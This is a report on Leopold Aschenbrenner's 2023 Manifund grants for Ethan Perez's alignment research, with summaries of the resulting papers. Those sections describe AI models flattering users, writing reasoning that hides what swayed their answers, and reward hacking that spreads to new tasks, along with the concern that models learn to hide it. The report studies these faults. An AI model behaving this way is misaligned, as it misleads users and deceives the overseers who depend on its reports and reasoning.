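# Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 grants through Manifund

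## How Aschenbrenner came to direct $400,000

In 2023 the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner directed $400,000 in grants through Manifund, a US nonprofit that runs a funding website. The money came from an anonymous donor. Aschenbrenner gave all of it, in two payments of $200,000, to one project, which covered computing costs for research on language models under Ethan Perez, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic.

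Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, such as GPT-4, that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of it consists of experiments on models that run on their developers' servers, so outside researchers have to pay to send them text over the internet. API credits are prepayments for this use, and the charge depends on how much text the model processes. Eight of the eleven full-time researchers in *4 different projects*, the Manifund proposal that Aschenbrenner funded, came from a training programme called MATS (then SERI MATS). *April 2023* (Bergal, 2023), a list of grants from a charity called the Long-Term Future Fund, described MATS as an eight-week programme that pairs promising alignment researchers with mentors.

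### How regranting works

Regranting is giving by proxy. A donor hands a budget to a few chosen people, the regrantors, and each of them decides independently which projects should receive it. The regrantor never owns the money. Manifund set out the procedure when it launched its programme in 2023:

1. A donor pays money to Manifold for Charity, the registered US charity behind Manifund.
2. The donor divides the money among regrantors of the donor's choice, and can later raise the budget of one who does well.
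3. A regrantor picks a project and writes an explanation of the choice. Most grants start with a conversation between the regrantor and the recipient, but anyone looking for money can also post a proposal on the site and hope that a regrantor takes it up.
4. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission. If it passes, they move the money to the recipient's account on the site.
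5. The recipient withdraws the money and spends it on the project.

Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks after that first conversation. Its public ledger for Perez's account shows the end of the process. $200,000 came in for the project and $200,000 went out, then another $200,000 and a separate $100 donation came in and $200,100 went out.

Manifund deliberately keeps the check in the fourth step light. It does not restrict the causes that regrantors may support. Registered charities and individuals can receive money, for-profit companies sometimes can, and political campaigns cannot. Regrantors may fund their own projects, though staff examine these more closely. Manifund can veto any grant for any reason but promises to defer strongly to the regrantor's judgement, so in practice the use of the money depends almost entirely on which regrantor the donor picks.

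Supporters of the model see that as its strength. One person can decide faster than a committee. A regrantor who works in a field also hears about people and projects that a central office would miss, and can start projects instead of waiting for applications. For a donor with no time to study alignment research, choosing a person whose judgement they trust is much easier than choosing among research proposals.

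The drawback is that nobody else has to agree to a grant. A commenter on the launch post had worked at the Long-Term Future Fund, where several fund managers score each application and the average decides. The commenter wrote that they did their best grantmaking in a team, but conceded that voting was too cumbersome for many small grants. Manifund's founder replied that voting made sense above some threshold, and suggested $100,000 as an example. Each of Aschenbrenner's payments was twice that size, and under the programme's rules he alone chose where the money went, subject to the staff's check.

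### The 2023 programme

Manifund's first project was impact certificates, a scheme in which investors pay for a charitable project up front and earn a return if it later wins a prize. It took up regranting after its staff met an anonymous donor, whom they call D, in May 2023. According to Manifund's review of the year, D liked the regranting programme that the FTX Future Fund had run in 2022 and wanted to put $1.5 million over the year into a similar one, with regrantors of D's choosing. Manifund already had a website, charitable status and a way of paying people, and its staff were, by their own account, in a lull.

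They agreed, and then decided that five regrantors were too few. A larger group would talk to each other more and would find a wider range of projects. So Manifund added a second tier out of its own budget, most of which came from a general support grant from another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Here the staff could afford to gamble on people with little or no record of making grants. By the end of the year the two tiers looked like this:

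| | Large regrantors | Small regrantors |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 5 | 11 |
| Budget for each | up to about $400,000 | about $50,000 |
| Total pool | $1.4 million | $400,000 |
| Source of the money | donor D | Manifund's own budget |
| Grants they initiated | 5 | 11 |
| Grants they supported | 15 | 41 |

Aschenbrenner was one of D's five regrantors. His $400,000 was more than a quarter of the large regrantors' pool and about a fifth of the $2.06 million Manifund sent to all projects in 2023.

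The five large budgets were limits of $400,000 each, not guaranteed sums. Together they came to $2 million, but the pool held only $1.4 million, so Manifund could cover them only if some of the five left money unspent. For most of the year that seemed likely. Aschenbrenner committed the last of his budget on 24 October. In the last weeks of December, three of the other four sent in many recommendations, and Manifund had to reject two grants that it would have approved at another time.

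None of the regrantors were paid. The Future Fund had paid its regrantors, but Manifund's founder suspected that the Future Fund's pay scheme had created bad incentives, so he chose to launch with volunteers and revisit pay later. The lack of pay probably mattered more for regrantors with large budgets than for those with small ones. D had picked people with strong credentials and demanding jobs, and Manifund later concluded that a $400,000 budget was not enough to get them to spend much time looking for grants to make.

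For every grant, Manifund also publishes the names of the regrantor and the recipient, a description of the project, the amount and the regrantor's reasons. The staff wanted outsiders to be able to criticise decisions, and wanted regrantors to build up a record that future donors could judge. Anyone with a grant too sensitive to publish had to apply elsewhere. Readers can therefore still see Aschenbrenner's reasons for both payments in his own words, which is unusual for a private donor's money.

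The programme outlived its first round. Manifund has run regranting for AI safety every year since 2023.

### FTX and the origin of the model

The timing of Manifund's scheme owed much to the bankruptcy of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022. The FTX Future Fund, which depended on his money, collapsed too. It had been a major funder within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Manifund's staff wrote that the collapse had severely disrupted funding in the movement and that applicants were waiting unusually long for decisions. The staff had been through such waits themselves. Their scheme had an obvious appeal because it let one person approve a grant within two weeks.

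The regranting scheme came from the same failed fund. Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022) announced it on 28 February in *The Future Fund's regranting program*. They offered part-time grantmakers budgets, typically of $250,000 to a few million dollars, to spend over about six months, and had already invited a first group of 21. They argued that large funders do not always know about the best opportunities, so a decentralised approach was worth trying. By Manifund's count, the Future Fund gave out about $100 million over the programme's six months, some fifty times what Manifund had to work with a year later.

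Aschenbrenner had helped to launch the regranting model under which he later received a budget, and he co-wrote a review that Manifund cited in support of it. In that review, *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022), the Future Fund judged regranting very promising for finding new people and projects. This is weak evidence, because the fund was assessing its own programme about four months after opening, when few of the grants could have produced much. Manifund could also draw on its own experience, since its sister company Manifold, a forecasting site, had raised its first investment after an offer from a Future Fund regrantor.

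D's reasons for choosing Aschenbrenner in particular are less clear. Manifund described D's picks in general terms, as well-credentialed people with great judgement. But D admired the Future Fund's regranting, and Aschenbrenner had co-written its announcement, which seems likely to be part of the reason.

### Aschenbrenner's career before and after the grants

Aschenbrenner was born in Germany and entered Columbia University at 15. According to Fortune (2025), he graduated at 19 as valedictorian. As a student, he co-founded the university's effective altruism group and wrote a paper with the economist Philip Trammell during an internship at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford.

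He then joined the FTX Future Fund, which named four people on its team when it opened in February 2022: Nick Beckstead as chief executive, Aschenbrenner, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Aschenbrenner seems to have been junior only in age. Marginal Revolution's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) called him "a driving force" behind the fund, although the economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes that blog, was hardly neutral, having given him a grant when he was 17.

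The job lasted about nine months. The whole team resigned on Thursday 10 November 2022, and Reynolds (2022) reported it the next day in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. Aschenbrenner was one of five people who signed the resignation letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues). Much of the money behind the fund turned out to have come from FTX's customers. Fortune found no evidence that anyone who worked at the fund knew this or did anything illegal.

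In 2023 he joined the new "superalignment" team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The team worked on ways to control future AI systems far more capable than people. The standard method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. RLHF depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, which they may not be able to do once a model is more capable than they are. Perez's proposal dealt with the same weakness, among other things. Aschenbrenner therefore had some experience of giving money away before he received his Manifund budget, nearly all of it from one very large and short-lived fund, and he worked in the field he chose to support.

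OpenAI fired him in April 2024, six months after the second payment, and accused him of leaking internal information. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the real cause was a memo he had written criticising the company's security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on how soon AI might match and then surpass human intelligence, and launched a hedge fund of the same name to invest based on that view.

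The fund grew quickly, partly with borrowed money. Fortune (2026) reported that it borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. When AI stocks fell in July 2026, it lost 67% in a month and sold most of its public holdings to the investment firm Citadel. It was still up 88.5% for the year through September and had stopped borrowing, according to the investor letter described in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). In mid-November, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* put the fund's assets at more than $10 billion, mostly in private companies, and reported that Aschenbrenner was in talks about borrowing again.

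## The two payments and the reasons he gave

### The first $200,000

In late August 2023 Perez told Aschenbrenner that the researchers he was supervising were badly short of computing power and API credits. A couple of days later Aschenbrenner gave them $200,000. In a comment on the project's Manifund page, he wrote that getting them moving again, and quickly, was very valuable. He expected the money to last about two months.

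The August date for the first payment is inferred from other evidence. Aschenbrenner dated his second payment 24 October, and Manifund wrote in its review of 2023 that it came two months after the first. Perez's proposal cites a post on deceptive AI that he and three colleagues published on 8 August, so the first payment must have come after that. The money had also already helped to finish two papers for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, which suggests it arrived before the conference's late September deadline.

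The researchers needed so much computing because their experiments put the same questions to a model many times with small changes. One of the four projects studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before it answers. To test whether the answer depends on those steps, a researcher inserts a mistake into them and lets the model continue. If the answer never changes, the model probably was not using the reasoning it wrote. A proper test repeats this for every question, with the mistake in several places, and the researcher reruns it all for each new way of training or prompting the model. Perez wrote that the tests were ready and that computing costs were now a significant bottleneck. Another project used long prompts full of examples, which are also expensive to run.

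The eleven researchers had no common employer. Those from outside MATS came from Oxford, University College London and New York University. Perez therefore proposed that FAR, an alignment research nonprofit, administer the money. The ledger for Perez's Manifund account shows both withdrawals, so FAR presumably received the funds from him and paid the bills.

Aschenbrenner's first payment covered the proposal's full $200,000 goal. Another Manifund user, Vincent Weisser, then suggested keeping the page open in case the group wanted more money. Aschenbrenner's second payment and someone else's $100 donation later brought the total to $400,100, about twice the goal.

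### The second $200,000

On 24 October Aschenbrenner wrote that the projects were making exciting progress and that he was granting his "remaining $200k" to support them. He gave his reasons in a few short sentences and pasted below them a progress report from Perez, which contained most of the argument for paying again.

Perez reported that two projects had become conference submissions. One examined whether human feedback causes sycophancy, the tendency of some models to tell users what they want to hear. The other extended RLHF to models that handle images as well as text. Some of the first payment had evidently gone to this second project, which was not among the four in the proposal.

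Three of the original projects were still running. Perez expected a paper on chain-of-thought reasoning in about two months. He hoped for public results from the other two, on debate between models and on models that learn to cheat, within about four months. He said he might also start new projects with the winter MATS researchers or other people outside Anthropic, and that all of these could use OpenAI credits. The group had enough money for about six more weeks, and its costs were about to rise because the next debate experiments needed a lot of computing.

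The second payment was partly for finishing known work and partly for whatever Perez chose to do next. Aschenbrenner was also under less pressure than when he made the first. In August the group was already stuck, but in October he had six weeks in which he could have asked for a budget or looked at other projects. He did not mention doing either in his comment.

### His reasons

Aschenbrenner's reasons were mostly about Perez himself. He called Perez a "kickass researcher" and added that he seemed very competent at getting things done. All four projects built on papers or posts that Perez had co-written, so Aschenbrenner had a record to judge him by, but he did not discuss it in his comment or give an example of what he admired.

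He said much less about the research, calling the projects "worthwhile empirical research directions in my opinion". He did not explain why debate might work, or which of the four he would have kept if he could fund only one. He raised a doubt about the researchers' experience, but answered that their supervisor, Perez, was very optimistic about the projects, and he put a lot of weight on that. A supervisor's optimism about his own projects is weak evidence alone, since almost everyone who asks for a grant is optimistic. It is stronger evidence from someone who has often been right before, and Aschenbrenner seems to have thought Perez was such a person.

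This way of choosing was normal for the programme. In a later post about what makes a good regrant, Manifund (2025) borrowed a rule from startup investing, "Fund people, not projects". The same post named computing costs as a good use of fast grants. Aschenbrenner similarly wrote that he was glad Manifund's regranting existed for this purpose. When credits run out, experiments stop even though the researchers, code and data are ready, so even a few weeks' wait for a committee is a serious delay. The payments were larger than usual, though. Each was at least four times the top of the range Manifund gave in 2025 for its usual regrants, which was $5,000 to $50,000 for early-stage projects.

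Aschenbrenner also valued the training that the project would provide. He thought the MATS researchers were "probably pretty junior", so much of the benefit might come from what they learned. He expected less from the papers as a result, but even if they proved to be of little value, the field would still gain people who had run serious experiments. It is impossible to tell how much of the $200,000 he would have paid for training alone.

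His last reason was that he wanted more experimental alignment research outside the AI companies. A grant for credits lets outsiders run experiments that company staff can run without paying. The projects were only partly independent, though, because the person directing them worked at an AI company.

Aschenbrenner also hesitated because he was trying to get more credits through OpenAI to cover some of the costs, and he wanted to see how that went before committing anything further. This was sensible, since he worked there and was well placed to ask, and free credits would have left him $200,000 for a different project. Neither his October comment nor Perez's report mentions whether he succeeded. By then Perez was still listing OpenAI credits among the things he would need for his next projects, which suggests that any free supply was not enough.

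### What he had written in March

Aschenbrenner's essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* explains more fully why he thought experiments of this kind were worthwhile. He published it on his blog, For Our Posterity, on 29 March 2023, five months before the first payment. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

He complained that hardly anyone was working on the problem. He accepted an estimate that the world had about 300 full-time technical safety researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning in general. By his count, about seven out of 400 people at OpenAI worked on aligning systems more capable than humans. The eleven researchers under Perez would have made up almost 4% of the estimated 300, so a shortage of credits that held them all up was a significant problem.

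He was just as unhappy with what the 300 were doing. He doubted that mathematical proofs or abstract work on decision theory would help much, because nearly all progress in modern AI had come from trying things out. He argued that alignment was a solvable machine-learning problem, and that researchers should think hard about which methods might still work on systems beyond human supervision, and then test them on the models they already had. "Empirical" was therefore high praise from him, and the four projects fit the description. The work on sycophancy looked for ways human feedback goes wrong, and he had singled out dependence on human supervision as the central weakness of RLHF.

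The essay fits the grant less well on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for and against an answer so that a person, or a weaker model, can judge it better. Debate is one of several methods that use AI to strengthen human supervision. In March Aschenbrenner had called the AI companies' plans along these lines the closest thing to a plausible plan, but also unambitious and an embarrassing best effort for the field. He thought they should be a fallback. In August he was paying for some of that work. He could consistently support a fallback when the main plan did not exist, but he did not say at the time that he saw it this way.

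The gap in scale is wider. The essay called for billion-dollar efforts staffed by the best machine-learning researchers in the world, while his two payments came to 0.04% of a billion dollars and supported mostly junior people. He had compared the existing effort to "giving a few grants to random research labs" during a pandemic, and his own payments were closer to that than to what he wanted, though his budget was too small to fund an effort of the size he proposed.

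### How far the money went

Perez's report allows an estimate of how fast the group was spending. If the first $200,000 arrived on 24 August, was the group's only money, and would have run out six weeks after 24 October, it would have lasted 103 days, at about $1,900 a day or $58,000 a month. Moving the first payment ten days earlier or later gives a range of roughly $53,000 to $65,000 a month. If OpenAI or anyone else was also contributing, the group's real costs were higher.

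That is well below the $100,000 a month implied by Aschenbrenner's guess that the money would last a couple of months. At the slower rate, the second payment would have run out in mid-March 2024, or somewhat sooner once the debate experiments started.

How much text the money bought depends on the model. OpenAI charges by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. For most of 2023, its list price for the standard version of GPT-4 was 3 cents per 1,000 input tokens and 6 cents per 1,000 output tokens. On 6 November, two weeks after the second payment, OpenAI introduced a cheaper version called GPT-4 Turbo. The figures below are estimates of how much text $200,000 would have bought if the group had spent it all on one kind of use.

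| Use | List price per 1,000 tokens | Tokens for $200,000 | Approximate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, input | $0.03 | 6.7 billion | 5 billion |
| GPT-4, output | $0.06 | 3.3 billion | 2.5 billion |
| GPT-4 Turbo, input | $0.01 | 20 billion | 15 billion |
| GPT-4 Turbo, output | $0.03 | 6.7 billion | 5 billion |

Experiments can use up billions of words quickly. A question with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output cost 6 cents on GPT-4. A chain-of-thought test that runs 1,000 questions with a mistake inserted at each of ten places requires 10,000 such calls and costs $600. If the eleven researchers shared $58,000 a month equally, each could run about nine tests of that size a month. Someone comparing many ways of prompting a model could use up that share in a week.

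The real mix was certainly different. The group could run some tests on older models at a twentieth of the price or less. It also had costs unrelated to GPT-4's list price, since the project covered "other expenses" and Perez planned to have people judge the debates.

### The later grant to Epoch AI

Aschenbrenner directed one more grant through Manifund, giving $200,000 to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, over December 2024 and January 2025. It cannot have come from his 2023 budget, which he had used up more than a year earlier, so it does not belong in the 2023 total.

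The money was for the pilot of a new benchmark, a standard set of tasks for measuring what AI systems can do. According to Manifund's page, the grant would pay for API use, people to label data, a software engineer and part of the researchers' salaries. Aschenbrenner wanted a benchmark that would help predict when AGI would arrive, and especially when AI could do AI research by itself. He thought credible forecasts of this would be valuable to policymakers.

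Aschenbrenner kept the public description short for confidentiality. He had reviewed a proposed budget, but only Manifund could ask to see it. Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, approved the grant but noted that the write-up was sparser than the staff would have liked. Chen accepted that Epoch AI did not want anyone to copy the idea before release, and added that Manifund would have been happy to give it money with no conditions.

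Aschenbrenner listed two reservations: the pilot might not work, and Epoch AI already had other funders, though none for this effort. He declared no conflicts of interest. He planned to spend some of his time mentoring the pilot, a larger role than he had described for himself in the Perez project, which Perez supervised.

The benchmark was not FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, although Aschenbrenner praised FrontierMath in his write-up. The two are easier to confuse because FrontierMath had its own pilot. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the technology investor Nat Friedman funded that pilot and OpenAI commissioned the 300 main problems. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, before Aschenbrenner's grant.

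It is unclear whether the new benchmark ever came out. Aschenbrenner had told Chen to expect the pilot perhaps in spring and the full version more likely in summer. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Funders* page still listed his $200,000 as "Pilot for New Benchmark" and did not name a resulting benchmark. The same page lists a "small pilot for new benchmark" among Epoch AI's work with Anthropic in 2024, but does not connect the two.

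## What the money supported

On the Manifund page, Perez described four projects for the eleven researchers. He and his collaborators later published work related to each project, and the vision-and-language paper he mentioned in his October report. It is less clear how much of this work the grant paid for, because the researchers thanked Manifund in only one of the five publications.

### Sycophancy and human feedback

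The first project looked for faults that RLHF causes. Perez was especially interested in behaviour that gets worse as models become larger and better at winning approval, since building a bigger model would not fix it. His group had already found models that flattered users or repeated their misinformation back to them, but did not know whether models learned this from people's ratings or had already picked it up from the text they first trained on. To find out, the researchers used API credits to have LLMs write large sets of test questions and analyse records of human ratings.

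Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In one test, they challenged the assistant's answer, even when it was right, by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. In another test, the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer at the start. This lowered accuracy by as much as 27%, with the largest drop for Meta's LLaMA 2. The assistants also gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to have written it.

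These tests show that sycophancy was common, but not why. To look for the cause, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from an existing Anthropic dataset, in which people had chosen the better response of each pair. GPT-4 compared the two responses on 23 features, such as how truthful they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model of the choices:

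P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature in people's choices, and σ converts the total into a probability. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices outside its training data, about as many as a far larger model trained on the same data.

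In RLHF, developers train a preference model to imitate people's choices, then train the assistant to score well with it. Sharma and colleagues gave the preference model behind Claude 2 266 common misconceptions, each with a reply that agreed with the user and one that corrected them. The model scored the agreeable reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeable reply as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts.

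Human feedback is partly responsible for sycophancy, which answers Perez's question. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed too.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) later separated the stages more cleanly by measuring 13 versions of openly available models at successive points in their training. Models trained only to predict text seldom dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. When the user named an alternative answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training includes practice on example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the result does not show that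 human ratings are the only cause.

### Debate

The second project tested whether debate could help a judge who could not work out the answer alone. Perez had earlier found that debates between models helped people answer hard questions, but only when the models could quote from a trusted document. He now wanted to know whether debates would still help if models wrote their own arguments. Early results suggested that debates between copies of GPT-4 helped Claude, then a weaker model, and he wanted credits to try more variants on a larger scale.

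*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Two copies of a model read the story, and one argued for the right answer while the other argued for the wrong one. The judge, a person or another model, picked an answer after three rounds without ever seeing the story. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. For comparison, the researchers tried a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

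| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time. Human judges did almost as well as readers in an earlier study who could read the story and answered 89% of such questions correctly. Model judges fell further short of the 92.5% they reached when they could read the story. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters.

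One worry about debate is that a skilled debater could win with a false answer. To test this, the researchers had the debater write several versions of each argument, and another model chose the one most likely to convince a judge. As debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more from this selection. With a single adviser, judges became less accurate, because the extra persuasiveness mostly helped advisers arguing for the wrong answer.

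This method needed a lot of computing. For the main results, the model wrote 16 versions of every argument, so a debate with two debaters and three rounds required 96 drafts before anyone judged it. The researchers also compared 20 kinds of debater in a tournament.

Khan and colleagues won a best paper award at ICML 2024, another large machine-learning conference, but they answered only part of Perez's question. The models wrote their own arguments but could support them with verified quotations, and Khan and colleagues warned that without these a debater could invent a different story. The judges also lacked information rather than ability. Debate may work less well when the debaters can reason in ways that the judge cannot follow. Perez had planned to test whether debates help people check step-by-step solutions, for example in mathematics, which would have come closer to that case.

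Fleming later reproduced the benefit of debate in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a project for an alignment course, using very little computing and without making the debaters more persuasive. The basic result may therefore not have needed a large budget, although the persuasion experiments did.

### Reasoning that reflects how a model reaches its answer

Chain-of-thought reasoning would be a useful safety check if the steps a model writes were the ones that led to its answer, because people could then check them for mistakes or bad intentions. Perez's earlier research had found that a model's answer sometimes doesn't depend on the steps it wrote, which is what the tests with inserted mistakes detect. It had also found that something in the prompt, such as the user's opinion, can influence a model without being mentioned in its reasoning, so that the model writes a plausible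 argument for the answer the user seems to want. The third project looked for ways of training or prompting models that would reduce both problems, and each attempt required running the tests again.

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) addresses influences on a model's answer that its reasoning doesn't mention. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo a question with no hint and kept its reasoning. They then added a line suggesting a randomly chosen answer and trained the model to give the original reasoning anyway. This doesn't require knowing the right answer, because the training only aims to make the model reason the same way with and without the hint.

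The researchers trained the model on this one kind of hint and tested it on nine kinds of influence, using questions from datasets left out of the training. For most of these, they measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when something in the prompt pushed it toward that answer. When they asked "Are you sure?" or changed the order of the options, they counted how often the model changed its answer. As a control, they gave another copy of the model the same amount of training without hints.

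| Influence on the model | Before training | Control | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the hint used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight influences not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

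The improvement on "Are you sure?" is encouraging because the model was never trained on that question. Training barely helped with the order of the options, perhaps because there is no extra text for the model to learn to ignore. It also slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary questions, from 62.9% to 61.5%.

It is less clear that the training made the model's reasoning more faithful. The training made the model harder to sway, but when the researchers read 1,040 answers in which a model had followed the influence, they found that it seldom mentioned the influence, either before or after training. Chua and colleagues argued that consistency is still the right goal, because an explanation is faithful if people can use it to predict what the model will do in similar cases. The trained model was still far from meeting that standard. When the researchers reworded a question without changing its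 meaning, its answers varied slightly more than the original model's.

None of the five publications, including the one by Chua and colleagues, tried to fix the other problem, in which a model's answer does not depend on its own steps. Results on "Are you sure?" improved, but among the later models that Yao and colleagues tested in 2026, every version with further training still gave way to objections.

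### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, such as telling a human grader something false but pleasing. The fourth project was about what happens when training penalises a model for attempting to reward hack. The model might stop, or it might learn to avoid being caught. Researchers had mostly argued about such deception in theory, and Perez wanted small, controlled examples that they could study. He called these "model organisms", after the animals biologists use in laboratories. The experiments involved showing models many earlier attempts, either in very long prompts or through extra training, both of which are expensive.

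The closest published match, on a slightly different question, is *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues, 2024). It tests whether a model that learns to exploit flaws in some tasks will also exploit flaws in unfamiliar ones. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was rewarded for exploiting flaws in four sets of tasks, it did so 2.6 times as often in four new sets. The increase varied from 1 to 19 percentage points.

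The experiment shows that such behaviour can spread, but gives little evidence of how often it would in practice. The tasks were simple multiple-choice questions, and a much larger share of them had exploitable flaws than in ordinary training. In the comments below the report, one of the researchers was still very uncertain how much the effect would matter in real use. The report also left for future work Perez's original question of whether attempts to prevent reward hacking stop it or only teach models to hide it. The project as he proposed it does not seem to have led to a published answer.

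### Vision-and-language models

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) describes training a simulated humanoid robot with CLIP, a model that handles both images and text. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the robot is doing. Writing a formula for the reward is hard for a task like kneeling, and asking people to score thousands of attempts is expensive. The researchers instead wrote a single description, "a humanoid robot kneeling", and used CLIP to score how well each picture of the robot matched it.

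CLIP turns both the sentence and the picture into lists of numbers, or vectors. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

reward = (t · s) / (|t| |s|)

Here t is the vector for the sentence and s is the vector for the picture. The reward increases as the two vectors get closer, so the robot learns to move into positions that match the description, as measured by CLIP.

The robot learned five of the eight positions that the researchers tried, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position, with a 100% success rate in each. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and never learned to stand on one leg or cross its arms. One of the researchers judged the attempts from recordings, and counted a success if the robot held the position for at least half of the attempt. In the standard simulation the robot knelt successfully in only 36% of attempts, but more realistic colours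 raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. Only the largest of four versions of CLIP could teach the robot to kneel.

The connection to the rest of the grant is loose. *VLM-RM* (2023), a summary on FAR's website, points out that research on using one model to supervise another had mostly involved language-only tasks. The researchers' robot offered a way to study it with images. In the paper, they also warned that CLIP could misread what a person wanted, and that anyone using the method would need a separate check on the result. But most of the experiments tested whether the method works, and a cheaper way to train robots is useful for many purposes besides safety. The costs also differed, because the researchers ran CLIP on graphics processors and so needed computing power rather than API credits for this part of the work.

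### How closely the papers are tied to the grant

Rocamonde and colleagues were the only ones to thank Manifund, in a list with Open Philanthropy, the ETH AI Center and other funders. They did not say which grant they meant, but the one for the Perez project is the obvious candidate. Perez proposed the research, FAR lists the paper among its own work, and Perez had told Aschenbrenner about an ICLR submission on vision and language. The paper appeared at ICLR 2024, although it does not quite fit his description, "extending RLHF to vision-and-language models", because it used CLIP in place of human feedback.

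The link between the grant and the sycophancy paper depends on Perez's word. The paper matches one of the two submissions in his October report. Sharma and colleagues published it at ICLR 2024, with Perez as supervisor, and thanked Open Philanthropy for funding for computing and OpenAI for credits, but not Manifund. Perez was hoping for more money when he wrote the report, so he had a reason to credit the grant generously, but he was also well placed to know which projects had used it.

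For the other three publications, the evidence is indirect:

| Publication | Subject | Link to the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Debate | Thanked FAR for funding |
| Chua and colleagues | Faithful reasoning | FAR funded one researcher for part of the project |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Reward hacking | Thanked FAR for funding or computing |

FAR was due to administer the grant, so some of this support may have come from Aschenbrenner's budget, but it could equally have come from other funds. FAR described itself in *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023) as a research institute with varied projects, and the researchers in all three cases also had support from Anthropic. The link to the grant is weakest for the reasoning paper, because FAR's contribution there went to a person, while the grant was mainly for computing.

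The researchers' universities also support these matches. Khan was at University College London, and Chua's co-authors included Hunar Batra at Oxford and Miles Turpin at New York University. The proposal named all three universities. The dates roughly fit too. The debate paper came out in February 2024, about when Perez had predicted, and the reasoning paper came out in March, later than he had expected. The reward-hacking report came later still, since the researchers used a version of GPT-4 Turbo from April.

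The Sharma and Khan teams also thanked OpenAI's programme of free credits for academic research. Neither team thanked Aschenbrenner, so they may have applied for the credits without his help. Either way, their work on sycophancy and debate used more computing than the grant alone paid for.

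## Was it a good use of the budget?

The first payment is easier to defend than the second. In August, eleven researchers were short of computing power, and few funders could have helped them within days. By October, they had enough money for six more weeks, and a much larger funder, which already knew Perez, was about three months from paying for the same kind of work.

### Speed

Aschenbrenner committed the first $200,000 a couple of days after hearing about the shortage. If the group had been unable to run anything for a month, it would have lost eleven researcher-months. The real loss would have been smaller, since people short of credits can still write code and analyse old results. But the ICLR deadline was about a month away, and the two teams that submitted papers had little time to spare.

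Speed mattered much less in October. Manifund advised its 2025 regrantors to leave organisations' yearly planning to Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which are slower but have far more money. Paying for months of further research is closer to yearly planning than to an emergency. Aschenbrenner could have kept some of his budget free by paying for one month at a time and watching for other funding. But Perez was about to start expensive debate experiments, which are hard to plan without knowing whether the money will last. Monthly payments would also have taken more of Aschenbrenner's time.

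### What would have happened without the grant

Perez was already known to Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety work. In October 2021, it gave $425,800 to FAR, then called the Fund for Alignment Research, so that Perez could hire and supervise four engineers. It then gave $463,693 over 18 months for research he led on misalignment in language models, bringing the total for work under Perez to nearly $890,000. It also gave FAR $625,000 in December 2022, according to its *FAR AI — General Support (2022)*.

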